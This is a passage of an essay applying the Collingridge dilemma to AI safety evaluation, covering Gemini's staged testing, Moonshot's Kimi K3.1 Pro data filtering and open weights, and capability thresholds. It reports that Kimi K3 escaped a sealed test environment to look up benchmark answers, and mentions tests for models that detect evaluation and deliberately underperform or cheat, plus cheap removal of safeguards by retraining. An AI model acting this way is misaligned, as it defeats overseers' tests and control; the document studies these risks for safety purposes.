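Collingridge's own proposal was incomplete. In *The Management of Scale* (1992), he called for different interest groups to share power over a technology, each with a veto. He did not say how to identify the people a new technology would affect before it had affected them, or how weaker groups would withstand pressure from stronger ones. A group that profits from a mistake could also use its veto to block the correction.

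## Gemini: Google DeepMind's case for testing at several stages

Croy's objection turned the Collingridge dilemma into a question of timing, and researchers at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models, treat it as one. In two papers led by Laura Weidinger, they argue that developers should evaluate a model at several stages, because early results leave more room for change and later results provide more information about harm. They put more of their effort into finding mistakes sooner, whereas Collingridge tried to make mistakes easy to correct.

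### Early tests and late tests

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) applies the dilemma to evaluation and concludes that developers should start evaluating a system when they plan it and continue after its release. Early tests of the training data and a small, unrefined model can help developers decide whether the data are fit to use and whether to continue training.

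A model might give bad medical advice to people who write in Swahili. When choosing training data, an engineer can count the medical texts in Swahili and add more, but the count is little help in predicting whether anyone will be harmed. Partway through training, the engineer can test a checkpoint with medical questions and still change the remaining data. Just before release, doctors can read the finished model's answers, which are much better evidence, but the only remedies left are further fine-tuning or making the model refuse to answer. After release, a clinic can find out whether patients followed the advice, but some of them may already be ill.

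After working on the first Gemini models, Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues (2024) repeat the argument in *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models*. They add that early testing works only if researchers have already found measurements they can take during training that give a meaningful signal about harm much later. Researchers can easily count Swahili texts, for example, but they also have to show that the count predicts the quality of the advice.

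This argument doesn't establish that several tests are better than one good test just before release. Whether they are depends on how well early results predict the finished model's results, how quickly repairs become more expensive, and whether the tests find different flaws.

### What Google DeepMind did for Gemini

The work began with teams of varied expertise assessing the likely impact of models still in development. They drew on published surveys of the risks and observed what happened with models already in use. Earlier releases suggested that people would ask about medical topics, employment and current affairs, so the evaluators gave those subjects particular attention. Collingridge could have accepted this kind of foresight because it relied on a record of similar cases.

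Rare and extreme harms leave no such record. For a later model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes how staff looked for ways the model might substantially help someone cause mass harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They used published literature, case studies, surveys of experts and their own judgement. The report calls the resulting estimates of harm "highly uncertain", and staff used them to decide which scenarios deserved attention first. Ranking scenarios requires less precision than calculating an expected value, but it still leaves out any scenario that nobody imagined.

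The next step was development evaluations, which developers run repeatedly while building a model. Google DeepMind had written rules for Gemini on matters such as child safety, hate speech, factual accuracy and harassment, and the development teams checked how well successive checkpoints followed them. There were too many answers for people to read, so the teams often used software that imitated human raters. They also used ready-made tests such as BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias.

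Before release, a separate group ran assurance evaluations with prompts that the development team had not seen. These covered the most critical categories and informed the decision whether to release the model. The company's Responsibility and Safety Council, a panel of senior staff, met beforehand to learn how to read the results. Human testers also held conversations with Gemini and changed their approach as it replied, which isn't possible with a fixed list of questions. Outside organisations tested the model too. They could find gaps in the company's own tests, but they needed access before release, computing time and help from Google's engineers.

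Google then launched products gradually. It gave some of them to trusted testers first, and ran tests specific to a country or language before entering a new market. Afterwards it monitored users' feedback and adjusted the model. The gradual launch is the part of the programme closest to Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps. A fault found among a few thousand testers affects fewer people, and the company can deal with it before other businesses build on the faulty behaviour.

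All of this is the company's own account of its work. The 2024 paper gives no failure rates and no example of a checkpoint result that led developers to change the model. The closest example is a review of early models that handled images as well as text. It showed that the existing tests for discriminatory bias were inadequate, so researchers designed new ones. The paper is therefore good evidence that Google DeepMind tested Gemini at several stages, but much weaker evidence that the early testing made Gemini safer.

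### Why developers don't see the final test

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Development evaluations are targets by design, because developers use them to decide what to improve. This makes them weaker evidence of safety, for two reasons.

Developers may train a model to pass a test without fixing the problem the test was meant to detect. Suppose a team tries 1,000 dangerous requests on a checkpoint, which answers 50 of them badly. The team then trains the model on those 50 until it handles them all correctly. The failure rate on the test is now zero, but the model might still answer 40 out of 1,000 new requests of the same kind badly. Test results can also become misleading by accident when test questions appear on the internet and end up in the training data, which is known as data contamination.

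The other reason is chance, which applies even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose a team tries 200 dangerous requests on each of twenty checkpoints, and every checkpoint's true rate of bad answers is 5%. The checkpoints will fail ten times on average, but if the failures are unrelated, the checkpoint with the fewest will typically fail only about five times. If the team picks that checkpoint and reports its score, it will understate the true failure rate by about half.

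Fresh prompts correct both errors, because the model has not trained on them and nobody has used them to choose a checkpoint. In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues also want the people who test the model to be separate from those who develop it. Developers should be unable to work out what the assurance test contains, and using independent evaluators outside the company would make the contents easier to keep secret and add credibility.

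The separation is hard to maintain. When a model fails an assurance evaluation, the developers have to learn something about the failure to repair it. After several rounds of this, they know the test quite well, and it has become a development evaluation. The evaluators then need new prompts, which take time and expertise to write. Secrecy also limits outside scrutiny. Weidinger and colleagues want scientists to be able to examine evaluation methods, but they acknowledge that publishing a test in full makes contamination and gaming more likely.

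Withholding prompts does not make the release decision independent. A company can run an honest assurance evaluation, get a bad result and release the model anyway. The 2023 paper recommends that results have consequences, such as delaying a release or suspending a system already in use, but at the time each company was largely responsible for arranging this itself.

### Capability, human interaction and systemic impact

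The 2023 paper sorts evaluations into three layers by what they examine. At the capability layer, evaluators examine the AI system and its parts, including the training data. At the human interaction layer, they study the people who use the system or come across its output. At the systemic impact layer, they study effects on larger systems such as the economy, public institutions or the natural environment.

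Researchers have to answer a different question about misinformation at each layer. A capability test can count how often a model states falsehoods. Finding out whether people believe them takes an experiment with people, because belief depends on who is reading, what they are trying to do and whether the product carries a clear warning. Whether the falsehoods damage public knowledge on a large scale depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking and of trusted news sources. A model with a fairly high error rate might do less harm among experts who check everything than a more accurate model would among people who have stopped checking.

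Researchers can work at any layer at any time. The paper accepts that the layers follow the course of development "to some extent", but rejects reading them as a timetable, with capability tests during training, studies of users at release and studies of society some years later. Before a model exists, researchers can inspect its intended training data, study the psychology that leads people to trust a machine too much, and look at how comparable technologies affected employment.

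This helps with the dilemma because developers can study effects on people and society while the model is still easy to change. A company that plans a homework assistant could watch pupils use an older chatbot for a term and find out whether they learn less. The results would carry over imperfectly, since the new model will be more capable and pupils may use it differently. But the company would learn something about the harm itself at a stage when a capability test could only measure the software. The paper concedes that some systemic effects will remain unknown until after deployment.

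Few such tests existed. Weidinger and colleagues collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by 10 October 2023. Most measured capabilities, and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. About three quarters examined only text, four covered audio, and none covered video. Even well-covered subjects had large gaps. Of 83 evaluations of how models represent social groups, 17% examined the association between gender and occupation, while age, religion and disability received little attention. The survey is three years old, and newer tests have filled some of the gaps.

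Part of the imbalance comes from how long tests take. An automated test runs in minutes, so a developer can apply it to every checkpoint, but its conditions are artificial and it captures little of what happens to people. A study that follows users for months is more realistic but far too slow to repeat for each checkpoint. The tests that are easiest to run early are therefore also the least informative about harm, even setting aside that the model is unfinished.

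Late evidence can be poor too. The paper mentions the link between social media and teenagers' eating disorders, which people suspected for years before there was good evidence. The effect on each user was small and mixed with many other influences. In such cases, the information problem lasts until someone can separate the technology's effects from those other influences.

The paper therefore assigns the main responsibility for capability tests to model developers, and the study of users to companies that build applications. It says governments or other outside bodies are often best placed to study effects on society. Google builds both the Gemini models and many of the products that use them, so the first two duties both fall on Google.

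### What Google tests now, and when

The range of tests has changed a good deal since the first Gemini. On 30 September 2026, Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) announced a model for coding, office work and cyber defence that was "rolling out soon". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, assesses whether the model could help people build weapons of mass destruction, break into computer systems or manipulate others, with independent outside testing in all three areas. It also assesses the risk that people lose control of the model, and checks whether the model cheats or does more than a user asked. Other tests measure how well the model's safeguards withstand attempts to get round them.

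The report also considers how much the model could speed up AI research. It finds no significant speedup of the whole process, but says some parts are becoming automated while humans remain involved.

Some of these subjects are recent additions. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its critical capability levels, its name for capability thresholds, only in September of that year. The Argon report's chapter on weapons also examines whether the model can tell that it is being evaluated and deliberately underperform. Withholding prompts does not prevent this, because a model may recognise a test without having seen its questions before.

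Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, calls for protocols to detect dangerous levels of capability "throughout the model lifecycle". The Argon report also covers the period after launch, including monitoring and action against the accounts of people who misuse the model. The commitment to test at several stages therefore remains. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the shorter summary of Argon's design and evaluation 13 October 2026. That date doesn't show when the company ran its tests, because the page lists each card by the day it was published or last updated. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) says the company may revise a card to include new evaluations as a model changes.

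The gap between testing and publication became an issue with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted a spokesperson who said that Google had carried out both development and assurance evaluations before releasing the model. The spokesperson first told the magazine this on 2 April and promised a report and model cards, but a week later Google had still published no card. When a six-page card appeared, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called it "meager" and wrote on social media that its lateness was worrisome, Fortune reported. If the spokesperson was right, Google had the safety knowledge in time, but people outside the company were still in the early stage of the dilemma, when too little is known, while the public was already using the model.

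The card also left out absolute numbers for Google's tests of whether Gemini 2.5 Pro followed usage policies, according to the AI Agent Index, a database hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Developers can use relative figures to see whether a change reduced the failure rate, but anyone deciding whether the model is safe enough to release needs to know the rate itself.

Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report once per model family. Bankston worried that versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity might then go without separate published results, even though fine-tuning can markedly change a model's behaviour. The same doubt applies to any early test, because its result strictly applies only to the version tested. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Anthropic, a rival developer, ran its final safety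 evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same version that it released, which removes the doubt but means the result comes late.

### Whether early results predict the finished model

Developers would like to use a small model to learn about a large one, or a checkpoint to learn about the finished model. In 2023, Weidinger and colleagues thought that smaller versions gave some indication of a model's abilities and risks but were not enough, because some risks appear or become more serious only as a model grows.

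Google DeepMind's interpretability team has studied where in training Gemini acquires its safety properties. After pretraining, the main training run, developers usually carry out supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which a scoring system rewards the better of the model's own answers. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* describes applying SFT, with Gemini's own mixture of examples, to a model that had only been pretrained. The team concludes that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning.

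If that is right, an evaluator could test Gemini after SFT and learn much of what matters about its tendencies before the last stages of training. But the finding concerns properties in general, and a model could keep its overall tendency to refuse dangerous requests through reinforcement learning and still acquire a serious new fault.

The team had expected a different result, and it warns that the finding may not apply to other companies' models or to future versions of Gemini. A commenter on *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* suggested that Google's staff might simply be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety. This is a serious objection to relying on the result. Google presumably wants reinforcement learning, the later stage, to have an effect, since its *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) lists both that and supervised fine-tuning among its methods for making models follow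 its safety policies. If its engineers get better at reinforcement learning, the finished model will differ more from the version that went into that stage, and early tests will predict less.

Early results are more useful for some flaws than for others. If a checkpoint can already write working attack software, the finished model almost certainly can too, unless the developers act to prevent it. A checkpoint's failure to write such software doesn't show that the finished model will also fail. Tendencies such as flattery or cheating are hard to confirm or rule out before fine-tuning.

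### Whether late repairs cost more

The 2023 paper gives another reason for early testing, which is that the cost of fixing a hazard tends to rise exponentially over a system's life. It cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for this principle. For example, a designer can easily move a badly placed fuel tank on a drawing, but fixing it after the factory has built a thousand aircraft requires a recall.

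Software engineers have long held a similar belief, that programming errors are harder to fix the later they are dealt with. Tim Menzies and colleagues (2016) checked this against 171 software projects in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* and found no consistent or substantial increase in the effort needed to resolve problems later. They think the effect may occur in some kinds of project, but that developers should not assume it occurs in all of them.

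The study weakens the general rule but does not settle the question for AI. It measured the effort developers spent on repairs, whereas Collingridge also counted the damage a mistake does before anyone corrects it. A programmer may need ten minutes to correct a wrong interest rate in a bank's software, whether on the first day or a year after launch, but after a year the bank will owe its customers far more money.

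Faults in an AI model also vary more than those in ordinary software in how hard they are to fix after release. For a company that hosts its own model, a filter against a newly discovered kind of dangerous request takes about as much work to add after release as before it. The 2023 paper notes that developers can update software after deployment, "at some cost", and that this may make the dilemma less severe. But thoroughly repairing a fault that comes from the training data may require a new training run. The repair may also become harder if users have grown attached to the behaviour that the company wants to remove. Early tests are most worthwhile for flaws that a filter or a little fine-tuning won't fix.

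### When an early test pays

In an invented example, a flaw costs 1 unit to fix early in training, 10 at release and 100 once businesses and users depend on the model. An early test catches 40% of flaws, and a release test catches 70% of those that reach it. With the release test alone, the expected cost of a flaw is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 37.

The value of adding the early test depends on which flaws it catches. If the two tests miss flaws independently of each other, the release test still catches 70% of those that got past the early test, and the expected cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 37 = 22.6. If the early test catches only flaws that the release test would have caught anyway, 30% of flaws still escape both tests, and the expected cost is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 100 = 33.4.

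| Tests used | Caught early | Caught at release | Missed by all tests | Expected cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release test alone | – | 70% | 30% | 37 |
| Both, with independent misses | 40% | 42% | 18% | 22.6 |
| Both, early test finds nothing new | 40% | 30% | 30% | 33.4 |

An early test is equally accurate in the last two rows, but it saves 14.4 units per flaw in one and 3.6 in the other. Most of the larger saving, 11.88 units, comes from the 12% of flaws that would otherwise have escaped testing. The other 2.52 units come from fixing the remaining flaws sooner than the release test would have allowed.

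False alarms reduce the benefit of early testing. Suppose one model in five has a flaw, and the early test wrongly flags 30% of sound models, wasting 4 units each time through delay and needless work. False alarms then waste 0.8 × 0.3 × 4 = 0.96 units per model. If the tests miss flaws independently, the early test saves 0.2 × 14.4 = 2.88 units per model, three times the loss from false alarms. If their misses overlap completely, it saves 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.72 units, and the developer would do better without it. In that case, the early test would break even only if it wrongly flagged no more than 22.5% of sound models.

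Suppose Menzies and colleagues are right about repairs, so that in this example a fix costs 1 unit at release, the same as it does early, and becomes expensive only when people depend on the model. An early test that finds only what the release test would find then saves nothing, but one whose misses are independent of the release test's still saves about 2.4 units per model, well above the cost of its false alarms. The case for early testing can therefore hold even if repair costs don't rise exponentially before release, as long as the early test finds flaws that the release test doesn't.

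A later check can be worth more than an early one for the same reason. With the original costs and no early test, if a gradual launch reveals half the flaws that the release test missed, at a cost of 30 units each, the expected cost per flaw falls from 37 to 26.5. This saves much more than the early test does with complete overlap.

A developer with money for one more test should therefore choose one that checks for something different. Google DeepMind's separation of development and assurance evaluations only partly achieves this. Withholding prompts stops developers from tuning the model to the final test, but two sets of questions about hate speech, graded by similar software, are likely to miss many of the same faults. A trial with schoolchildren or in a hospital ward has a better chance of finding those faults, and the company can run one on an older model before it starts training the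 new one.

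## Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing dangerous knowledge before training, and releasing weights that cannot be recalled

A company that hosts its own model can still add a filter if its tests miss something. Moonshot AI, a developer in Beijing, would lose that option with Kimi K3.1 Pro because it had promised to publish the weights. Before release, it tried to reduce one danger by leaving material about cyberattacks out of part of the training, and it measured the effect.

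### What Moonshot removed

Moonshot began offering K3.1 Pro on its own computers on 23 October 2026. On 4 November it published the weights on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). Moonshot made the model by giving Kimi K3, released in July, much more training, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

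*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model became steadily better at turning software flaws into working attacks during the extra training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and to security exercises in the reinforcement learning that followed. Mid-training is the stage between the main training run and fine-tuning. Moonshot removed both the text and the exercises, and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

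The company therefore intervened before the extra training but after K3's main run. Leaving out data at that point limits what the model learns next but does not remove what K3 had already learned.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which a model gets a program with a recently disclosed flaw and a short hint, and has three attempts to exploit the flaw in a controlled environment. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks. A version of K3.1 Pro trained with the security material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%.

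### How much the removal achieved

The extra training with the security material raised the score by 57.2 percentage points, and leaving that material out reduced the gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still scored more than twice as high as K3. Most of the improvement in hacking therefore seems to have come from general training in programming, although Moonshot's filter may also have missed some security material.

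The removal doubled the share of tasks the model could not solve, from 9.5% to 19%, which is a larger effect than the change in percentage points suggests. But an attacker can partly make up for that by trying again. If every task were equally hard and each attempt independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts, against 54% for the unfiltered version. The released model would then solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the 90.5% that the unfiltered version solved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the released model may never solve some of them, so extra attempts would recover less than this.

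Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. The 9.5-point drop mattered by that standard because it took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model that scored 85.7% on the same test, to below it. Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

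A standard of this kind limits how much danger one release adds, but it sets no fixed maximum, because the permitted level rises whenever a competitor releases a stronger model. A closed model is also a doubtful benchmark for an open one. The company that hosts a closed model can watch for attacks and close accounts, so three months of public access to it is different from access that nobody supervises.

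### Why published weights are beyond recall

Most technologies get harder to control as they become entrenched, but a developer that publishes a model's weights loses control of them at once, before anyone depends on the model.

In Collingridge's terms, published weights have very low corrigibility, because the developer cannot correct a mistake in every copy, even if researchers discover it quickly. The developer can publish a better version, but someone who wants the dangerous ability will keep the old one. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has therefore warned that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

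According to Constantin, K3 drew scrutiny in August because it had escaped from a sealed test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. Its weights were already public by then, so Moonshot could use the discovery to improve its next model but could not change the copies of K3 that other people held.

Safeguards added late in training give little protection, because anyone who has the weights can undo them with further training. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says in a November report on Chinese AI that stripping the safeguards from one powerful open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing. A developer that plans to publish weights must therefore test the model before release and find a protection that survives retraining by others. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model might be one, because removing the model's refusals would not alone restore that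 knowledge.

### Filtering from the start of training

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, about one four-hundredth of K3's size. Some models learned from the full data, and others from data without text that might help someone make a biological weapon.

To build the filter, another AI model drew up a list of telling terms from 24,453 documents on relevant biology. The filter flagged every training document that contained at least two of these terms, which was about 8% of the documents in the main run. The strict version dropped every flagged document. A milder version did the same except in the last part of the training data, where a small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, reviewed the flagged documents and let roughly half of them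 back in. Filtering with the classifier took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on harmless facts close to the dangerous ones. They did not test whether the models could help make a weapon. They first had to fix the multiple-choice test, because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, when blind guessing among four choices should score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a format in which the model judges each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

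For comparison, they applied circuit breaking to models trained on the full data. This method disrupts a finished model's internal processing of dangerous material.

| Test | Filtering before training | Circuit breaking after training |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated knowledge | No noticeable loss | Little loss |
| Dangerous topics, choices shown together | Knew less than the unfiltered model | Slightly better protection than filtering |
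| Dangerous topics, answers judged separately | About as good as guessing | Slightly weaker protection than filtering |
| Further training on dangerous topics | Held for up to 10,000 steps | Failed more than ten times sooner |
| Further training on ordinary text | Still held | Quickly failed |
| Dangerous text supplied with the question | No protection | Protected |
| Further training and supplied text together | No protection | No protection |

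The early and late methods did about equally well on the finished models, so a company that tested only the version it was about to release would have had no strong reason to prefer filtering. The methods differed when the researchers retrained the models as an outsider might. Even harmless retraining defeated circuit breaking, so a business that adapted such a model to its own documents could accidentally remove the safeguard.

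O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps of training is still not much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power. The harmless data set and test they used had cost other researchers over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. No one knows how much of it an attacker would need.

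The filter also can't stop a model from using dangerous text supplied to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model, so the model may add little. That is less reassuring when the text is hard for a layperson to understand, because language models explain difficult texts well. Combining the filter with circuit breaking helped against supplied text, but not if the attacker also retrained the model.

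The models were small and weaker than other open models of their size, and the experiment covered only one subject. A much larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. The researchers' attacks can show that a protection fails, but not that it would withstand a better attack.

### Why hacking was harder to remove than biology

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for general tendencies. A fact about a particular virus appears in few documents, so a model trained without them is unlikely to learn it. But a model can pick up rudeness, or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, from almost any text. Other researchers had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving.

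Hacking probably falls somewhere between the two. Some of it depends on specific knowledge, such as how past attacks worked, and a filter can remove much of that. The rest is skill in reading code, noticing what its author overlooked and trying things until one works. Programmers need the same skill to fix bugs, so Moonshot could not remove it without ruining the model as a programming tool. An attacker can also give the model the program to be attacked, which supplies much of the necessary information. This resembles the case in the biology experiment where filtering gave no protection.

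Moonshot's late start may also explain part of the difference. Filtering K3's data from the beginning might have lowered the score further, but Moonshot would have had to pay for the main run again. Nobody can tell from the published scores how much of the difference each explanation accounts for.

Moonshot also didn't measure how the model scores after someone trains it on the missing material, which is the question that matters most for open weights. If modest retraining brings the score back to 90.5%, the removal will mainly have stopped people unwilling to make that effort. Outsiders have been able to run this test since 4 November, and any developer could run it on its own model before publishing the weights.

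### What outsiders and users can correct

Supporters of open weights argue that publication makes some errors easier to correct, because far more people can look for them. Researchers with the weights can retrain a model, examine its internal workings and repeat one another's tests without asking the developer's permission. O'Brien and colleagues published their own models for this purpose. On security, Moonshot similarly argues that open models help organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

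Users can also repair their own copies. If an open model gives poor medical advice in Swahili, a clinic can train its copy on better examples without waiting for the developer to fix the problem. Some users need control that no hosted service offers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on the phone, without a signal. A broadcaster in New Zealand has built speech models for te reo Māori, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them.

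Once a developer publishes a model's weights, each user controls whether its faults get fixed. This works well when a fault harms the user, who then has every reason to fix it, but fails when the user wants the dangerous behaviour and someone else suffers from it. Hacking harms someone other than the user, so openness does little to offset that danger except by helping defenders.

Outside scrutiny of open models is also incomplete. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Maier points out that Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro gave no general information about training data. Outsiders can therefore test the result of Moonshot's filtering, but they can't examine what the filter removed or missed.

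### Dependence on Chinese models

Users can come to depend on an open model even though no supplier can take it away. On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the report on Chinese AI mentioned above. They compare Chinese open-weight models to network equipment from the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

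The chairmen write that "the warning came early" about Huawei and the response came far too late. If they are right, Huawei posed the control problem without the information problem, much like climate change. They fear the same for AI. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports their prediction that removing entrenched Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

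Their evidence from companies supports a weaker claim. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), the delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost at once. A company that runs many interchangeable models has followed Collingridge's advice to keep its options open, perhaps without intending to. The prediction of several years rests on an analogy with telephone masts, and it concerns a dependence that has mostly not developed yet.

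The chairmen's claim that nobody knows where all the models are is better supported. Anysphere built the model behind its coding tool Cursor on one of Moonshot's, which became public only when an independent developer recognised it. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that both Cursor and DoorDash used Kimi models, so the chairmen are not the only source for the basic facts. DoorDash and the lodging company Airbnb had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so spending records are a poor guide to how far the models have spread. A government that wanted to remove them would first have to find them. The chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would make later corrections easier whether or not Chinese models turn out to be dangerous.

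The report also has a political purpose. The chairmen announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), which accuses China of trying to get American companies "addicted". The chairmen want an American open-weight programme and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Chinese experts had already called the inquiry politically driven in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), but Global Times is a state newspaper with its own interest in the matter.

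American open models would change whom businesses depend on and might reduce the risk of hidden Chinese influence. They would be just as impossible to recall. For now they are also further behind. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 93 days and Amazon's open model Ergo by 177, according to Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

### Releasing a model in stages

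Instead of keeping weights secret or publishing them immediately, a developer can host the model first and publish the weights later. Moonshot did this twice in 2026. It waited twelve days to publish the weights for K3.1 Pro, and it planned to wait about ten for K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

On 23 July, before K3's weights were public, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the model. *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops 'Without Pushback'* (Callahan, 2026) reports that K3's safeguards failed to stop it from helping with attacks. According to TechInformed, K3 completed an average of 17 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 11 for the strongest earlier open model and 28.5 for the leading American models. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small,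 poorly defended networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

Their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability was rougher than usual. According to NIST, the American standards agency, it came from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, whereas the estimates for other models drew on a larger and more varied set. Moonshot published K3's weights before the end of July, at most about a week after the assessment. That left time to postpone the release, but hardly enough to retrain a model of that size.

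An invented example shows the value of such an interval. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a new model has a serious danger nobody has noticed, a month of hosted use would have a 50% chance of revealing it, and the danger would do 100 units of harm once the weights were public. Waiting a month then prevents 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5 units of harm on average, provided that the developer acts on what it learns. If the delay deprives users of 1 unit of benefit, it is worthwhile only if the developer is more than 40% likely to act. Acting is harder for a developer that has already announced a release date for its weights, because changing the plan would break a promise.

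Moonshot also had a commercial reason to keep the interval short. Three days after unveiling K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers it had to turn away.

Hosted access also doesn't let testers retrain the model, so they can't find out how easily a stranger could remove its safeguards once the weights are public. A more useful intermediate stage would be to give the weights to a few trusted testers under contract, and set a publication date only after they had reported. That carries some risk of a leak, since any tester could copy the files.

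The gap between closed and open models provides a longer interval, though no single company controls it. In Import AI (2026), the AI Security Institute estimates that recent open models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Tests of the best closed models therefore give several months' warning of what anyone will be able to download. Software makers can use the closed models during those months to find and repair flaws in their software, but the warning is of little use for old systems that nobody maintains.

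## Capability thresholds: how long a dangerous ability can go unnoticed

Tests of the best closed models can show which dangerous abilities open models will soon have, but only after someone has discovered those abilities. Leading developers use capability thresholds to look for them. A developer names an ability it fears, such as breaking into computer networks, and decides what level of it would be dangerous. It then tests its models repeatedly and promises stronger safeguards for any model that reaches that level.

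The developer can't test constantly, so it also sets an alarm at a lower level, and the gap between the two levels is its safety buffer. Suppose danger begins when a model can attack a well-defended company without help. The alarm might go off when a model can carry out most of the attack but still needs a person for some of the steps. The developer can then restrict access, strengthen its filters or change the training before a model becomes dangerous. Thresholds are an attempt to use the period that Croy's objection allows for, when people know enough to justify a change and the change is still practical.

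### The 2023 proposal

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research groups considered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper recommends that before a large training run, a developer should test earlier and smaller models for warning signs and try to forecast the new model's results. The developer should repeat the tests at regular intervals during the run. If the results are worrying enough, it should delay or pause training, and it can then look for the cause, change its methods or train a weaker model.

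Shevlane and colleagues wanted the tests to range widely in difficulty, so that developers could see a model approaching a dangerous level of ability. They also advised developers not to promise customers or investors a particular model by a particular date.

In the same year METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed that companies set capability thresholds in advance and say what they would do if their models reached them (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*). The idea spread quickly. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the policies of twelve companies, including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, and most of those policies set such thresholds.

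### What the frameworks require in 2026

Google ties its tests to new models and significant changes rather than to a fixed schedule. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, it fully assesses a new frontier model before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has gained abilities that could undermine the case for releasing it. Between full assessments, Google relies on "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn it if a model might become dangerous before the next one. If progress is so fast that the buffer between an alert threshold and the dangerous level has become too small, Google may test more often or move the threshold. It may also reset a threshold that a model has reached, if it judges that the model is still far from dangerous. This makes false alarms easy to correct, but it also lets a company dismiss a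 warning it finds inconvenient.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests every three months and a sixfold buffer in scale between the models it tested and a dangerous one. In October 2024, the company lengthened the interval to six months. It explained that its latest tests had finished three days late and that some had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Staff had tested often to meet the three-month schedule when they could have been improving the tests. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold figure because it could not predict with confidence how large the buffer needed to be.

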